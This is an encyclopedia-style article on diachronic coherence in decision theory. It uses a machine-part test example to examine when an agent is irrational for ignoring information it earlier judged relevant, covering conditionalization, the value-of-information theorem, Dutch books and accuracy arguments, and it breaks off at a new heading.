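# Diachronic coherence: when an agent can be judged irrational for ignoring information it earlier judged relevant

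## What is being judged when an agent is judged over time

Diachronic coherence is consistency among an agent's beliefs, plans and actions at different times. Its counterpart, synchronic coherence, is consistency among an agent's beliefs and preferences at one moment. Both ideas belong to decision theory, which studies how an agent ought to choose given what it believes and values, and to formal epistemology, which uses probability to study belief. In this literature, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person.

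An agent that asks for information, gets it, and then acts as if it had not can look irrational without being so. People do this fairly often, as when a manager commissions a report and then follows the plan she had already chosen. She may have learned in the meantime that the report was unreliable, or she may have commissioned it only because company rules required one.

A charge of irrationality also needs a standard, which in this case has to come from the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of irrationality. Someone who believes in astrology against the evidence fails to respond to good reasons, which is a substantive failure. Someone who intends to shop today and believes that this requires getting on her bike now, but does not intend to get on it, has attitudes that do not fit together, which is a structural failure.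 An observer can spot the structural failure without any opinion on whether the shopping is worth doing. Ignoring information that one earlier judged relevant is also a structural failure, so the assessor need not agree that the information was relevant.

### Coherence at a moment and coherence over time

The simplest failures of coherence are synchronic, meaning they involve attitudes held at the same time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person is 75% confident that a proposition is true and 30% confident that it is false. If she bets in line with her confidence, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for one worth $100 if it is false. She will have spent $105 and will collect exactly $100 either way. Her mistake is holding both levels of confidence at once, since neither is a mistake on its own.

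The usual axioms of expected utility concern coherence in this sense. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known set in 1944, as conditions on preferences among lotteries (options that yield various prizes with stated probabilities). The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it must like C at least as much as A (transitivity). If B lies between A and C in its ranking, some gamble between A and C must be as good as B (continuity). Mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into two others must not reverse their order (independence). All four conditions relate preferences that the agent has at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that theories of this family apparently deal with a "one shot only" decision. An agent could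 satisfy every axiom on Monday and again on Tuesday, even if its ranking had reversed in between.

The standard argument for transitivity can obscure this because it describes a series of trades. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, a reference site on mathematics and AI alignment, gives a version with pizza. An agent prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. It starts with a slice of pineapple, pays a penny to switch to onion, then switches for free to mushroom and back to pineapple. It ends with the slice it started with and a penny less. The agent had all three preferences before the first trade, so a loss that builds up over several trades does not prove that the agent has been inconsistent over time.

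A diachronic requirement has to link attitudes held at different times. If an agent believes one thing now, it must believe or intend another thing later. It is hard to say how much later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on structural rationality describes the problem of "rational delay", which is that limited creatures need time to adjust their attitudes to new circumstances and should not be criticised for taking it. Some philosophers, including Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss, go further and deny that there are any diachronic requirements on belief.

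### The basic terms

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. P(H) is the agent's credence in a hypothesis H. The agent's credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, add up to 1.

Conditionalization is the standard rule for changing credences. On learning E, the agent adopts as its new credence in H the credence it earlier had in H given E:

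P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E), provided P_old(E) is above zero.

The agent drops every possibility that E rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1, which preserves the ratios between them. E has to be everything the agent has just learned, so an agent that reads a gauge and also notices that the gauge is broken must conditionalize on both facts. *Conditionalization*, an article for the Blackwell *Companion to Epistemology*, traces the rule to the idea that what we learn should reflect what we earlier supposed. If an agent thinks a fault very likely supposing the alarm rings, it should think a fault very likely once the alarm has rung.

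Expected utility is the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an act a and possible states of the world s,

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s),

where u(a, s) is the utility of doing a when s is the true state.

A plan, or policy, is a rule that specifies what the agent will do in response to each thing it might learn. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) writes it as a function π from histories to acts, where a history is the record of what the agent has done and perceived so far. The function also covers histories that never occur, so observing what the agent does in a single run reveals only part of its plan.

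Dynamic consistency means still preferring, when the time comes, the action that one's earlier best plan prescribed. The philosopher Edward McClennen's phrase for it, which *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) adopts, is "consistency between planned choice and actual choice". In symbols, a plan π passes if, for every history h,

π(h) = the act a that maximises V(h, a),

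where V(h, a) is the value, as the agent sees it at h, of doing a and then carrying on with the plan. The way an agent looks ahead can be enough to break the condition. *Sequential Extensions* contrasts an agent that cares about everything up to a fixed final date, which is consistent, with one that always looks the same number of steps ahead, which is not. As the second agent moves forward, outcomes that it had left out of account come into view, and the act that looked best from a distance may no longer look best on arrival.

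An agent can change its behaviour over time and still be consistent. *Dynamic inconsistency*, an entry on the wiki of the online rationality forum LessWrong, gives two cases. In the first, a person decides on Tuesday that if she buys whisky on Wednesday and feels tempted, she still should not drink it before the weekend. She is inconsistent because she buys it on Wednesday and drinks it that day. In the second, a person does not want to swim on Tuesday and goes swimming on Wednesday. He is consistent because his Tuesday preference was only about Tuesday.

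### A machine part and a test

Suppose an agent runs a machine and has a credence of 0.4 that a certain part is faulty. The agent can replace the part, which has a utility of 70 whether or not the part is faulty, or run the machine without replacing it, which has a utility of 100 if the part is sound and 0 if it is faulty.

| | Part sound (0.6) | Part faulty (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
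| Replace | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Run | 100 | 0 | 60 |

Without more information, the agent should replace the part. But it can also buy a test for 5 that correctly identifies 90% of faulty parts and 90% of sound ones.

Conditionalization determines what the agent's credence in a fault should be after each result. A "faulty" result can come from a faulty part (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36) or from a sound one (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06), so its probability is 0.42. The credence in a fault should then rise to 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86. A "sound" result has probability 0.58, of which only 0.04 comes from faulty parts, so the credence should fall to 0.04 / 0.58, or about 0.07.

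| | Credence in a fault | Expected utility of running | Expected utility of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.40 | 60 | 70 |
| After "faulty" | 0.86 | 14.3 | 70 |
| After "sound" | 0.07 | 93.1 | 70 |

The table leaves out the price of the test. Once the agent has paid, it has lost the 5 whichever act it chooses, so the price cannot affect that choice. The price does matter before the agent pays, and the test is worth more than 5 to an agent that will use the result.

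Now for the suspect conduct. The agent buys the test, reads the result, and replaces the part whatever the result is.

### The act, the plan and the agent

An assessor might start with the single act of replacing the part. If the test result was "faulty", the assessor has no grounds for criticism, because the result called for replacement. By the agent's own figures, the test returns "faulty" 42% of the time, and then the agent's conduct looks the same as that of one that takes the test seriously.

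If the result was "sound", the agent has taken 70 when running the machine had an expected value of 93.1 given that result, and this could have happened in two ways. Perhaps the agent's credence in a fault fell to 0.07 and it replaced the part anyway. The act then conflicts with the agent's current beliefs, and an observer could see this without knowing anything about the past. Or perhaps the credence stayed at 0.4. Replacing the part is then the better act by the agent's current beliefs, 70 against 60, and an observer who considered only the moment of choice would find nothing wrong. The agent's error is that it did not revise its credence in response to the result.

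The second agent faces what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a dynamic choice problem, a series of choices that serves the agent's concerns badly although each choice seems well suited to them. This can happen without any failure to learn, as in John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God commands to sacrifice his son. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither outweighs the other, but they are not equal either. Then Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain, and may reasonably turn back at its foot. But turning back there is definitely worse than never having left, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. Even so, it is hard to identify the step at which Abraham went wrong.

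So the assessor may look instead at the plan. "Buy the test, then replace the part whatever the result" is worth 65 whether the part is sound or faulty. "Replace the part and skip the test" is worth 70 in both states. The first plan is therefore dominated, meaning that some available alternative is better in every state of the world. The assessor can see this without knowing how likely a fault is. A theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald connects this kind of failure with conditionalization. As Arbital states it, every non-dominated way of acting on observations matches the behaviour of an agent that starts from some consistent set of credences and updates them by Bayes's rule, the formula applied to the test above.

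Judging the plan is difficult because the agent may never have had it. An agent that meant from the start to replace the part, and did, is dynamically consistent, even though its plan wasted 5. An agent that meant to run the machine after a "sound" result, but then replaced the part, abandoned a good plan. Both agents leave the same record of payments and replacements, so showing that an agent was inconsistent over time requires evidence of what it intended when it bought the test.

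We can also judge the agent as a whole over the whole period. The usual example is Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the sirens. He would most like to hear them unbound and then sail home, but he knows that if he is free when he hears them, he will want to stay forever, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on decision theory grants that this choice is wise, but reports the view that Ulysses is still not a model agent. On this view, he is rational at the first choice but not over the whole period, because sailing home unbound would have been better. Decision theorists call an agent sophisticated if it predicts its own later choices as Ulysses does, and naive if it assumes it will follow whichever path now looks best. A sophisticated agent would have kept its 5 if it had foreseen that it would replace the part regardless.

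Faulting the agent as a whole assumes that there is a single agent to fault. *Dynamic Choice* considers only agents that remain answerable to some large, continuing concerns, and allows that inconsistent choices may be inevitable for someone too fragmented over time to have any. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) mentions the more drastic option of splitting a dynamically inconsistent "agent" into "multiple selves". For example, if a firm's safety office buys the test and its maintenance crew replaces the part without ever seeing the result, each may have acted sensibly. Whether the firm has been irrational depends on whether the firm is the right thing to judge.

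### What an assessor has to establish

Before calling the conduct irrational, then, an assessor has five questions to answer.

1. Did the agent judge the information relevant to this choice? Buying the test is some evidence that it did. But the agent may have bought it for the maintenance log, or because an insurer insisted.

2. Did the agent receive the information and keep it? A result that went to the wrong desk, or that the agent has since forgotten, was not available to it when it chose.

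3. What did the information call for? A "faulty" result called for replacing the part, which the agent was going to do anyway. Only a "sound" result called for something else.

4. Is there an excuse? Between reading the result and acting on it, the agent might have learned that the tester had a flat battery, or that a cheaper replacement had come on the market. It might also not have had time to think.

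5. Did the assessor fix the agent's beliefs and goals independently of the conduct under judgement? The verdict on replacing after a "sound" result rests on the starting credence of 0.4. Had the agent begun with a credence of 0.8 in a fault, running the machine after a "sound" result would have been worth only about 69, and replacing the part would have been correct after either result. An assessor who worked out the agent's beliefs from the replacement alone could always settle on a figure like that and find nothing to object to.

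## How to tell that the agent judged the information relevant

An agent can judge information relevant in at least three senses, and showing that one applies does not show that the others do. Information E has credal relevance to a hypothesis H if learning E would change the agent's credence in H, so that P(H | E) ≠ P(H). The agent may also treat E as relevant by being willing to give something up to learn it. E has plan relevance if the agent's plan prescribes different acts depending on what the agent finds out about E.

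Suppose the test in the machine example were right only 55% of the time, for sound and faulty parts alike. The agent's credence that the part is sound starts at 0.60. A "sound" result can come from a sound part (0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33) or from a faulty one (0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18), so it lifts that credence to 0.33 / 0.51, or about 0.65. Running the machine is worth 100 times the credence that the part is sound, and replacing the part is worth 70, so running pays only above 0.70. The agent should therefore replace the part even after a "sound" result. It should do the same after a "faulty" one, which lowers the credence to 0.55. The test has credal relevance and no plan relevance, and an agent that ignores it in action is acting correctly. (It would still be wrong to leave its credence at 0.60.)

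With these utilities, a "sound" result can change the agent's choice only if the test is right more than about 61% of the time. Suppose it is right 65% of the time. A "sound" result then makes running worth 73.6, which is 3.6 more than replacing. This result comes up 53% of the time, so the test adds 1.9 on average. An agent should use the test if it is free but refuse to pay 5 for it, so a refusal to pay does not prove that the agent thought the result irrelevant to its choice.

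Information can also matter to a plan without bearing on the hypothesis the assessor has in mind. Suppose the agent learns that replacement parts now cost so much that replacing is worth only 50. It should then run the machine, which is worth 60, even though its credence in a fault is still 0.4.

### The value-of-information theorem

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning something rather than before. A theorem about this value connects an agent's willingness to pay for information with the information's relevance to the agent's plan.

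The theorem answers a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. A racehorse may have one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and a different probability given that fact and many others. Each figure is correct relative to its own evidence, so why should a bettor prefer the second? As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 by proving that an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses, and expects to do better if the observation might change its choice. Leonard Savage had proved a version in 1954, and Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey had a version in the 1920s, in a manuscript published long after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

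The proof compares choosing now with choosing after the result. Let a stand for an act, s for a state of the world and e for a result.

1. An agent that chooses now takes the act with the highest expected utility. The value of doing so is

V_now = max_a Σ_s P(s) × u(a, s).

2. Each state can occur together with various results, so P(s) is the sum over e of P(s and e). Write f(a, e) for the part of an act's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is e:

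f(a, e) = Σ_s P(s and e) × u(a, s).

Then V_now = max_a Σ_e f(a, e).

3. An agent that waits will conditionalize on the result and then take the act that is best by its new credences. Seen from beforehand, the value of waiting is

V_later = Σ_e P(e) × max_a Σ_s P(s | e) × u(a, s).

Since P(e) × P(s | e) = P(s and e), this simplifies to V_later = Σ_e max_a f(a, e).

4. Let a* be the best act without the information. For each result e, the best act contributes at least as much as a* does, so max_a f(a, e) ≥ f(a*, e). Adding up over the results gives V_later ≥ V_now.

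The two values are equal only if a* remains a best act after every possible result, so free information has positive value for a choice exactly when some possible result would make another act better than a*. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize total income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or choose the best regime for each State. Choosing State by State cannot produce a lower total.

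For the test that is right 90% of the time, the figures for f(a, e) are as follows.

| | Result "sound" (0.58) | Result "faulty" (0.42) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 40.6 | 29.4 | 70 |
| Run | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Better act for each result | 54 | 29.4 | 83.4 |

The 54 in the second row comes from the case in which the part is sound and the test result is "sound", which has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and utility 100. The best plan is to run the machine after a "sound" result and replace the part after a "faulty" one. This plan is worth 83.4, compared with 70 without the test, so the test is worth 13.4. The whole gain comes from the "sound" result, after which running the machine is worth 23.1 more than replacing the part. Subtracting 5 for the test leaves a net gain of 8.4.

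Buying the test and then replacing the part whatever the result yields 65 in every state, while replacing it at once yields 70, so the first plan is dominated however accurate the test is. A coherent agent that buys the test only to help it make this choice therefore cannot also be planning to replace the part regardless of the result. The purchase also gives a rough idea of how accurate the agent thought the test was. With a starting credence of 0.4 and the same utilities, a test is worth 5 only if it is right at least 72% of the time.

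According to Torsell, Good argued that his theorem about gathering evidence also applies to evidence an agent already has, such as the evidence the suspect agent fails to use. He treated this evidence as a kind of record. Consulting the record is an observation, so the proof applies as long as consulting it takes almost no time or effort. If the test result is in a drawer, opening the drawer before choosing has the same value as running a free test.

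### What the proof assumes

Learning has to be free, which Ahmed and Salow take to mean that it uses up no time and forgoes no opportunities, as well as requiring no money. One can subtract a fixed price from the gain, as with the 5 above. The loss from a delay can be harder to measure. If the machine must start today, a perfect test that takes a week is no use for this choice.

Learning about the state must also leave it unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry for later use. He lights it to check that it is dry, which uses it up. A test that wears out the part would likewise change the state it was meant to check.

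The state can also change on its own while the agent observes it. Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, consider problems such as a naval search for a submarine that moves every day, in which the searcher must say where the submarine is on the final day. A longer search provides more looks but requires predicting a later position. If the submarine's movements leave the starting probabilities of its position unchanged, a longer search never lowers the value of the problem. With other starting probabilities, the value can fall with every added day. An agent that asked for a reading last month may have had good reason to think it relevant then, and may have equally good reason to disregard it now.

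Third, the theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and expects to keep doing so after learning the result. Skyrms's counterexample is a compulsive loser who updates his credences correctly and then picks the worst act available. The theorem also doesn't apply to some agents because they dislike risk or have imprecise credences.

Finally, the agent has to expect that it will conditionalize. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him conditionalize on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. The prisoner has no reason to want the experiment. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) partly relaxes this assumption by extending the result to agents that learn something without becoming certain of it, as when someone reads a gauge in poor light.

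How much the test is worth to the agent therefore depends partly on how the agent expects to respond to the result. If the agent pays for the test to help it make the choice, that is evidence that it expected the result to influence the choice.

Good's proof also assumes that an observer learns exactly one of several mutually exclusive results. Ahmed and Salow question this with the example of an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A person who glances at it can tell the position only to within one step. For 60 cents each, she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the position is odd or one that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, she gives each a probability of one half and buys neither. If the hand is at 53 and she looks, she can narrow the position only to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she buys the "even" ticket and loses. The same happens at every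 position, and she can work this out in advance, so she does better not to look. The example relies on the disputed idea that she cannot tell exactly what evidence the glance gave her. If she knew that it left her with 52, 53 and 54, she could infer that the hand was at 53. The machine test avoids this problem as long as the agent can read the word on the display.

### What stated credences show

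If an agent sincerely says that a "sound" result would make it much less worried about a fault, this establishes credal relevance. To establish plan relevance, the assessor also needs to know how much the agent's credence would change, what its utilities are, and which acts are open to it.

Whether credal relevance is enough to give information value can depend on which acts are available. In Ramsey's version of the theorem, the agent can adjust its acts continuously, and the best act depends on how probable it thinks the hypothesis is. Ramsey found that, under those conditions, learning a free fact has positive value unless the fact is irrelevant to the probability of the hypothesis.

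For example, suppose the agent can run the machine at any speed x from 0 to 1, and that the utility is 100 − 100(1 − x)² if the part is sound and 100 − 100x² if it is faulty. The best speed equals the agent's credence that the part is sound. Even the weak 55% test is now useful, because the agent should set the speed to 0.65 after a "sound" result and 0.55 after a "faulty" one, though the gain is only about 0.23. If the only options were to run the machine or replace the part, the same change in credence would not change what the agent should do.

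### What a payment shows

A payment shows that the agent wanted the information at that price, but not why. Skyrms mentions the possibility that knowledge is an end in itself, and a version of the theorem covers that case. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, attributes to Graham Oddie a proof that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of an agent's credences and very often raises it. An agent that cares about accuracy could reasonably pay for the 55% test and then replace the part whatever the result. So could an agent whose insurer requires a test certificate, or one that needs the result for another decision, such as how many spare parts to order. In experiments, people have also paid for information that does not alter their choice.

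These motives weaken the inference from the payment, but they do not always excuse ignoring the information. Suppose the agent buys the 90% test purely to satisfy its insurer, and the result is "sound". By the agent's own credences and utilities, running the machine is now worth 93.1 and replacing the part is worth 70. The reason for buying the test does not affect these values. An assessor who knows the agent's credences and utilities can therefore show that the result mattered to the choice without mentioning the payment. The payment is more useful as evidence when the assessor does not know them.

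If an agent requests free information, that is weaker evidence that it judged the information relevant than if it had paid. By the theorem, an agent that meets the assumptions cannot expect to lose by looking at free information, even if it is sure that nothing it sees will change its mind. For example, a manager who ticks a box to receive a free report may have had no particular use for it.

A buyer pays for information before knowing what it is. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) distinguishes the value that a buyer expects before seeing the information from the value it assigns afterwards. Applied to the 90% test, the paper's formulas give a net value of 18.1 after a "sound" result and −5 after a "faulty" one. The expected net value before the result is known is 8.4, so the purchase was sensible even when the result turned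 out to change nothing. The agent's payment was therefore a judgement about the test, made before there was a result. If the agent paid for a report on its own machine and received one on its neighbour's, its payment does not show that it considered the second report relevant.

One can separate these motives by asking what the agent would have paid to get the same result after making its choice. If it wanted the result only for that choice, the answer should be nothing. An agent that was curious or needed the certificate might still have paid the full price.

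### What a declared plan shows

The most direct evidence of plan relevance is the agent's statement, before the test, that it will run the machine if the result is "sound" and replace the part if it is "faulty". Merely mentioning the result is not enough, because the agent may plan to do the same thing whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow call this vacuous dependence, and they include it in their definition of making an act depend on the answer to a question. For example, "replace if sound, replace if faulty" has the form of a conditional plan, but an agent that follows it has no use for the test.

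A plan can also really depend on information that the agent never learns. Ahmed and Salow give the example of a bettor who programs a computer to choose between bets depending on a fact that the bettor may never discover. Similarly, the agent could fit a switch that starts the machine only after a "sound" result, and never look at the display. An assessor who finds that the agent did not read the result therefore cannot conclude that the agent ignored it.

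The assessor still has to ask whether the agent meant what it declared. A maintenance plan written to reassure an insurer may describe what the insurer wants to hear. The agent may also have revised the plan before the result came in, so an early draft is weaker evidence than an instruction still in force when the result arrived.

Even a sincere plan might be a bad one. Suppose the agent resolves to follow the 55% test, running the machine after "sound" and replacing the part after "faulty". The test has plan relevance for this agent, but the plan is worth 67.3 before counting the price of the test, while replacing the part whatever the result is worth 70. If the agent then sees "sound" and replaces the part anyway, it has departed from its plan and done better by its own figures.

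## What the earlier judgement commits the agent to once the information arrives

Before the test, the agent in the machine example had a credence of 0.4 that the part was faulty, and a conditional credence of about 0.857 that it was faulty given a "faulty" result. The conditional credence is a judgement about a supposed case. If the result is in fact "faulty", conditionalization requires the agent to adopt 0.857 as its credence. But we need an argument to get from what the agent thought when supposing the result to what it should think on learning it. An agent that reads the result and stays at 0.4 has an ordinary credence at that later moment.

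Philosophers have offered arguments about bets and about accuracy. Both concern credences, so they apply to the agent that stays at 0.4 but not to one that updates correctly and then replaces the part anyway.

### A sure loss from bets at two times

A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent considers individually fair but that together guarantee the agent a loss. The person who paid $105 for two tickets worth exactly $100 between them accepted one. In a diachronic Dutch book, the bookie offers some of the bets later than others. David Lewis wrote the diachronic argument for conditionalization as a course handout in 1972 and eventually published it as *Why conditionalize?* He had assumed the argument was well known but could not find it in print. Paul Teller presented it in a 1973 article, with Lewis's permission.

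Suppose the agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if some claim is true, at a price equal to its credence in the claim. Suppose also that it plans to keep that credence at 0.4 whatever the result, and that the bookie knows this.

1. Before the test, the bookie sells the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the part is faulty. The price is 0.857, and the bookie will refund it if the result is "sound". The agent thinks this is fair, because the ticket only matters if the result is "faulty", and its credence in a fault given that result is 0.857.

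2. The bookie also sells the agent a side bet that pays 0.457 if the result is "faulty". This is the difference between 0.857 and 0.4. The agent's credence in a "faulty" result is 0.42, so the fair price is 0.42 × 0.457 = 0.192.

3. If the result is "faulty", the bookie offers to buy the first ticket back for 0.4. The agent's credence in a fault is still 0.4, so it accepts.

| | Result "sound" | Result "faulty" |
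|---|---|---|
| First ticket | 0 (refund) | 0.4 − 0.857 = −0.457 |
| Side bet | −0.192 | 0.457 − 0.192 = +0.265 |
| Total | −0.192 | −0.192 |

The agent loses 0.192 per unit staked whatever the result. The condition of the part makes no difference, because the agent no longer holds a ticket on it.

More generally, an agent that plans to have credence q in H after learning E is open to a sure loss of

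P(E) × |P(H | E) − q|.

If q is above P(H | E), the bookie takes the opposite side of each bet. The loss disappears only when q equals P(H | E), as conditionalization requires. The bookie could also have based the bets on the "sound" result, after which the agent's credence should fall to 0.069. If the agent stays at 0.4, it loses 0.58 × 0.331, which is again 0.192. After a "faulty" result, the agent is right to replace the part, but its wrong credence still exposes it to the loss.

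A bookie can also exploit a less stubborn agent, and can do so without a ticket that carries a refund. In *Laws and Symmetry*, Bas van Fraassen describes Peter, who is watching tosses of a die with an unknown bias. Peter thinks ten biases equally likely, with chances of an ace of 1/10, 2/10 and so on up to 10/10. If the first four tosses are aces, conditionalization gives him a credence of 0.87 that the fifth will be too. A travelling preacher persuades him to give extra credence to hypotheses that would explain such a run well, which would raise that credence to 0.9.

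Before the first toss, a friend sells Peter three bets. The first pays $10,000 if the first four tosses are aces and the fifth is not, the second pays $1,300 if the first four are not all aces, and the third pays $300 if they are. Peter pays $1,371.72 in total, which is fair by his own credences. If the first four tosses are not all aces, the friend pays him $1,300. If they are, the friend pays him $300 and buys back the first bet for $1,000, which is fair at Peter's new credence of 0.1 that the fifth toss will not be an ace. Peter loses $71.72 either way. Unlike the agent with the machine, he has overreacted to his evidence, though only slightly.

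No pair of decisions will lead an agent that conditionalizes in this way to a sure loss. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, sets out the full result, which he credits to Bruno de Finetti. If an agent's updating rule fixes one response to each possible piece of evidence, some pair of decisions will lead the agent to a sure loss unless the rule is conditionalization. Like Good's proof, the result assumes that the agent will learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive propositions. It also assumes that the agent will be certain of what it learns and already had a credence in it. The argument also requires stakes for which utility is proportional to money, since it adds the outcome of an early bet to the outcome of a late one.

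### The cost in accuracy

We can make a similar argument without any bets, by asking how far the agent's credences are likely to be from the truth. A common measure is squared error. If the agent has credence q in a fault, its error is (1 − q)² if the part is faulty and q² if it is sound. Someone with credence p in a fault will expect q to have an error of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

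The expected error is lowest when q = p, so by this measure anyone expects their own present credence to do better than any alternative. Peter's friend could have used this measure to warn him. By Peter's original credences, announcing 0.9 after four aces has an expected error of 0.114, compared with 0.1131 for announcing 0.87.

In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace turned this idea into an argument for conditionalization. Before the test, the agent compares plans for responding to it, using its present credences to calculate each plan's expected error.

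| Result | Probability | Expected error if the agent stays at 0.4 | Expected error if it conditionalizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" | 0.42 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| "Sound" | 0.58 | 0.174 | 0.064 |
| Weighted average | | 0.240 | 0.089 |

Ignoring the result leaves the expected error at 0.24, the same as with no test. Conditionalizing reduces it to about 0.089. No other plan can do better, because the conditional credence minimizes expected error in each row. The value-of-information theorem has the same structure, with the utility of the later choice in place of accuracy, and Pettigrew counts it as a separate argument for conditionalization.

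The comparison depends on when the agent makes it. Suppose the result is "sound" and the agent has stayed at 0.4. Judged by that credence, staying put has an expected error of 0.24, and moving to 0.069 has one of about 0.35. The agent now expects to do worse by moving, although it expected to do better by its earlier credences. If it no longer cares what it used to think, this comparison gives it no reason to move.

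Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, score the agent's earlier credences and its planned later ones together, and look for an alternative that is more accurate in every possible case. This avoids relying on the agent's expectations. Applying the method to the machine requires the agent's credences in all four combinations of part and result. The alternative in the table below has somewhat different earlier credences, moves to 0.5 after a "faulty" result, and stays at 0.4 after a "sound" one. Total error is the sum of the squared errors over the four combinations, before and after the test.

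| | Part faulty, result "faulty" | Part faulty, result "sound" | Part sound, result "faulty" | Part sound, result "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's earlier credence | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Alternative earlier credence | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Agent's total error | 1.43 | 2.07 | 1.63 | 0.67 |
| Alternative's total error | 1.39 | 2.01 | 1.59 | 0.61 |

The alternative has the lower error in every column, so the agent's combination of credences and plan is dominated. (One claim in the original general theorem is false, but this example does not depend on it.) The alternative does not update well either. Its earlier credence in a fault given a "faulty" result is 0.25 / 0.40, or 0.625, but it plans to move only to 0.5 after that result.

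An agent cannot coherently regard the result as strong evidence and also plan to give it no weight, but neither this argument nor the Dutch book shows that the plan is what should change. If the agent had thought from the start that the test was worthless, it could coherently plan to stay at 0.4, since its credence in a fault given "faulty" would also have been 0.4.

### An agent with no rule to exploit

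In both arguments, someone knows in advance how the agent will respond. The bookie chose the side bet of 0.457 because the agent was going to stay at 0.4. Suppose instead that the agent has no plan and decides only when it sees the result. The bookie sells it the same two tickets, the result is "faulty", and the agent's credence rises to 0.95. The agent makes a profit of 0.358 if the bookie buys the first ticket back for 0.95, and otherwise keeps a ticket that may well pay out. The agent might still have stayed at 0.4 and lost 0.192, but nobody could have arranged that loss beforehand.

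Van Fraassen accepts that an agent that commits itself to a rule for revising its opinions should choose conditionalization, but he denies that it has to commit itself to any rule. Lewis had argued that a rational person would know what they would come to believe after each possible course of experience. Van Fraassen replies that this assumes the point in dispute. He imagines someone who can list everything that might happen, but who expects to "make up [their] mind then and there" and is confident of doing so sensibly. He sees nothing irrational in this person, because he thinks rationality permits any opinion it does not forbid. On his view, we may still call a particular change of mind reckless or foolish, just as we may criticise someone's choice of career, but we can't call it incoherent.

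If van Fraassen is right, the suspect agent could defend itself by saying that it bought the test, read "sound", thought about the result, and only then decided to stay at 0.4. The fact that it paid 5 for the test does not rule this out, because an agent can expect to respond sensibly to a result without knowing what its response will be.

Other agents fall in between, with a rule that allows more than one response to the same result. Pettigrew points out that the standard arguments assume a rule with exactly one response to each piece of evidence, and he finds no good motivation for that assumption. Suppose the agent conditionalizes after "sound", but after "faulty" might either stay at 0.4 or jump to 0.95. Its earlier conditional credence of 0.857 is a weighted average of those two figures, with weights of about 0.17 and 0.83. The agent is then safe from a sure loss, because its credences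 are the same as if it had conditionalized on the result and a further clue that either raised or lowered its credence. So an agent can sometimes ignore a result completely and still avoid a sure loss, provided that it might also have overreacted.

If the agent could only stay at 0.4 or move to 0.857, this defence would fail, because any average that gives weight to 0.4 is below 0.857. The bookie could sell the refundable ticket for 0.857 and offer to buy it back at the agent's later credence, an arrangement on which the agent could lose but never gain.

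### Reflection and the case of the drinker

Van Fraassen also proposed a principle about how an agent should regard its own future opinions. Reflection requires that

P(H | my later credence in H will be x) = x.

Briggs explains in *Distorted Reflection* that this amounts to treating one's future self as an expert. The agent's present credence should therefore equal its expected future credence, which is called the martingale property. An agent that plans to conditionalize on the machine test has this property, since 0.42 × 0.857 + 0.58 × 0.069 ≈ 0.4.

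The agent that plans to ignore the test also satisfies Reflection, because its credence is 0.4 now and it is certain that its credence will be 0.4 later. Whatever is wrong with ignoring the result, it is not a failure of Reflection. Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a diachronic Dutch book argument, but the principle has convincing counterexamples. If that kind of argument can support a false principle, we may not be able to trust it when it supports conditionalization.

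Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, gives the example of someone thinking about how they will feel after ten drinks. Suppose her credence that she could drive safely after the drinks is 0.1 now, and she knows it will be 0.9 once she has drunk them. A bookie can buy from her now, for 0.1, a ticket that pays 1 if she drives safely, and sell it back to her later for 0.9. She is certain to lose 0.8. But she is right to have a credence of 0.1 now, and it would be absurd for her to raise it to 0.9 just because she knows what drink will do to her judgement.

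Critics raised many cases of this kind, often modelled on Ulysses, who also foresees a time when he will not be thinking clearly. When van Fraassen (1995) answered these critics, he no longer relied on Dutch books to support the principle.

### Two people who disagree

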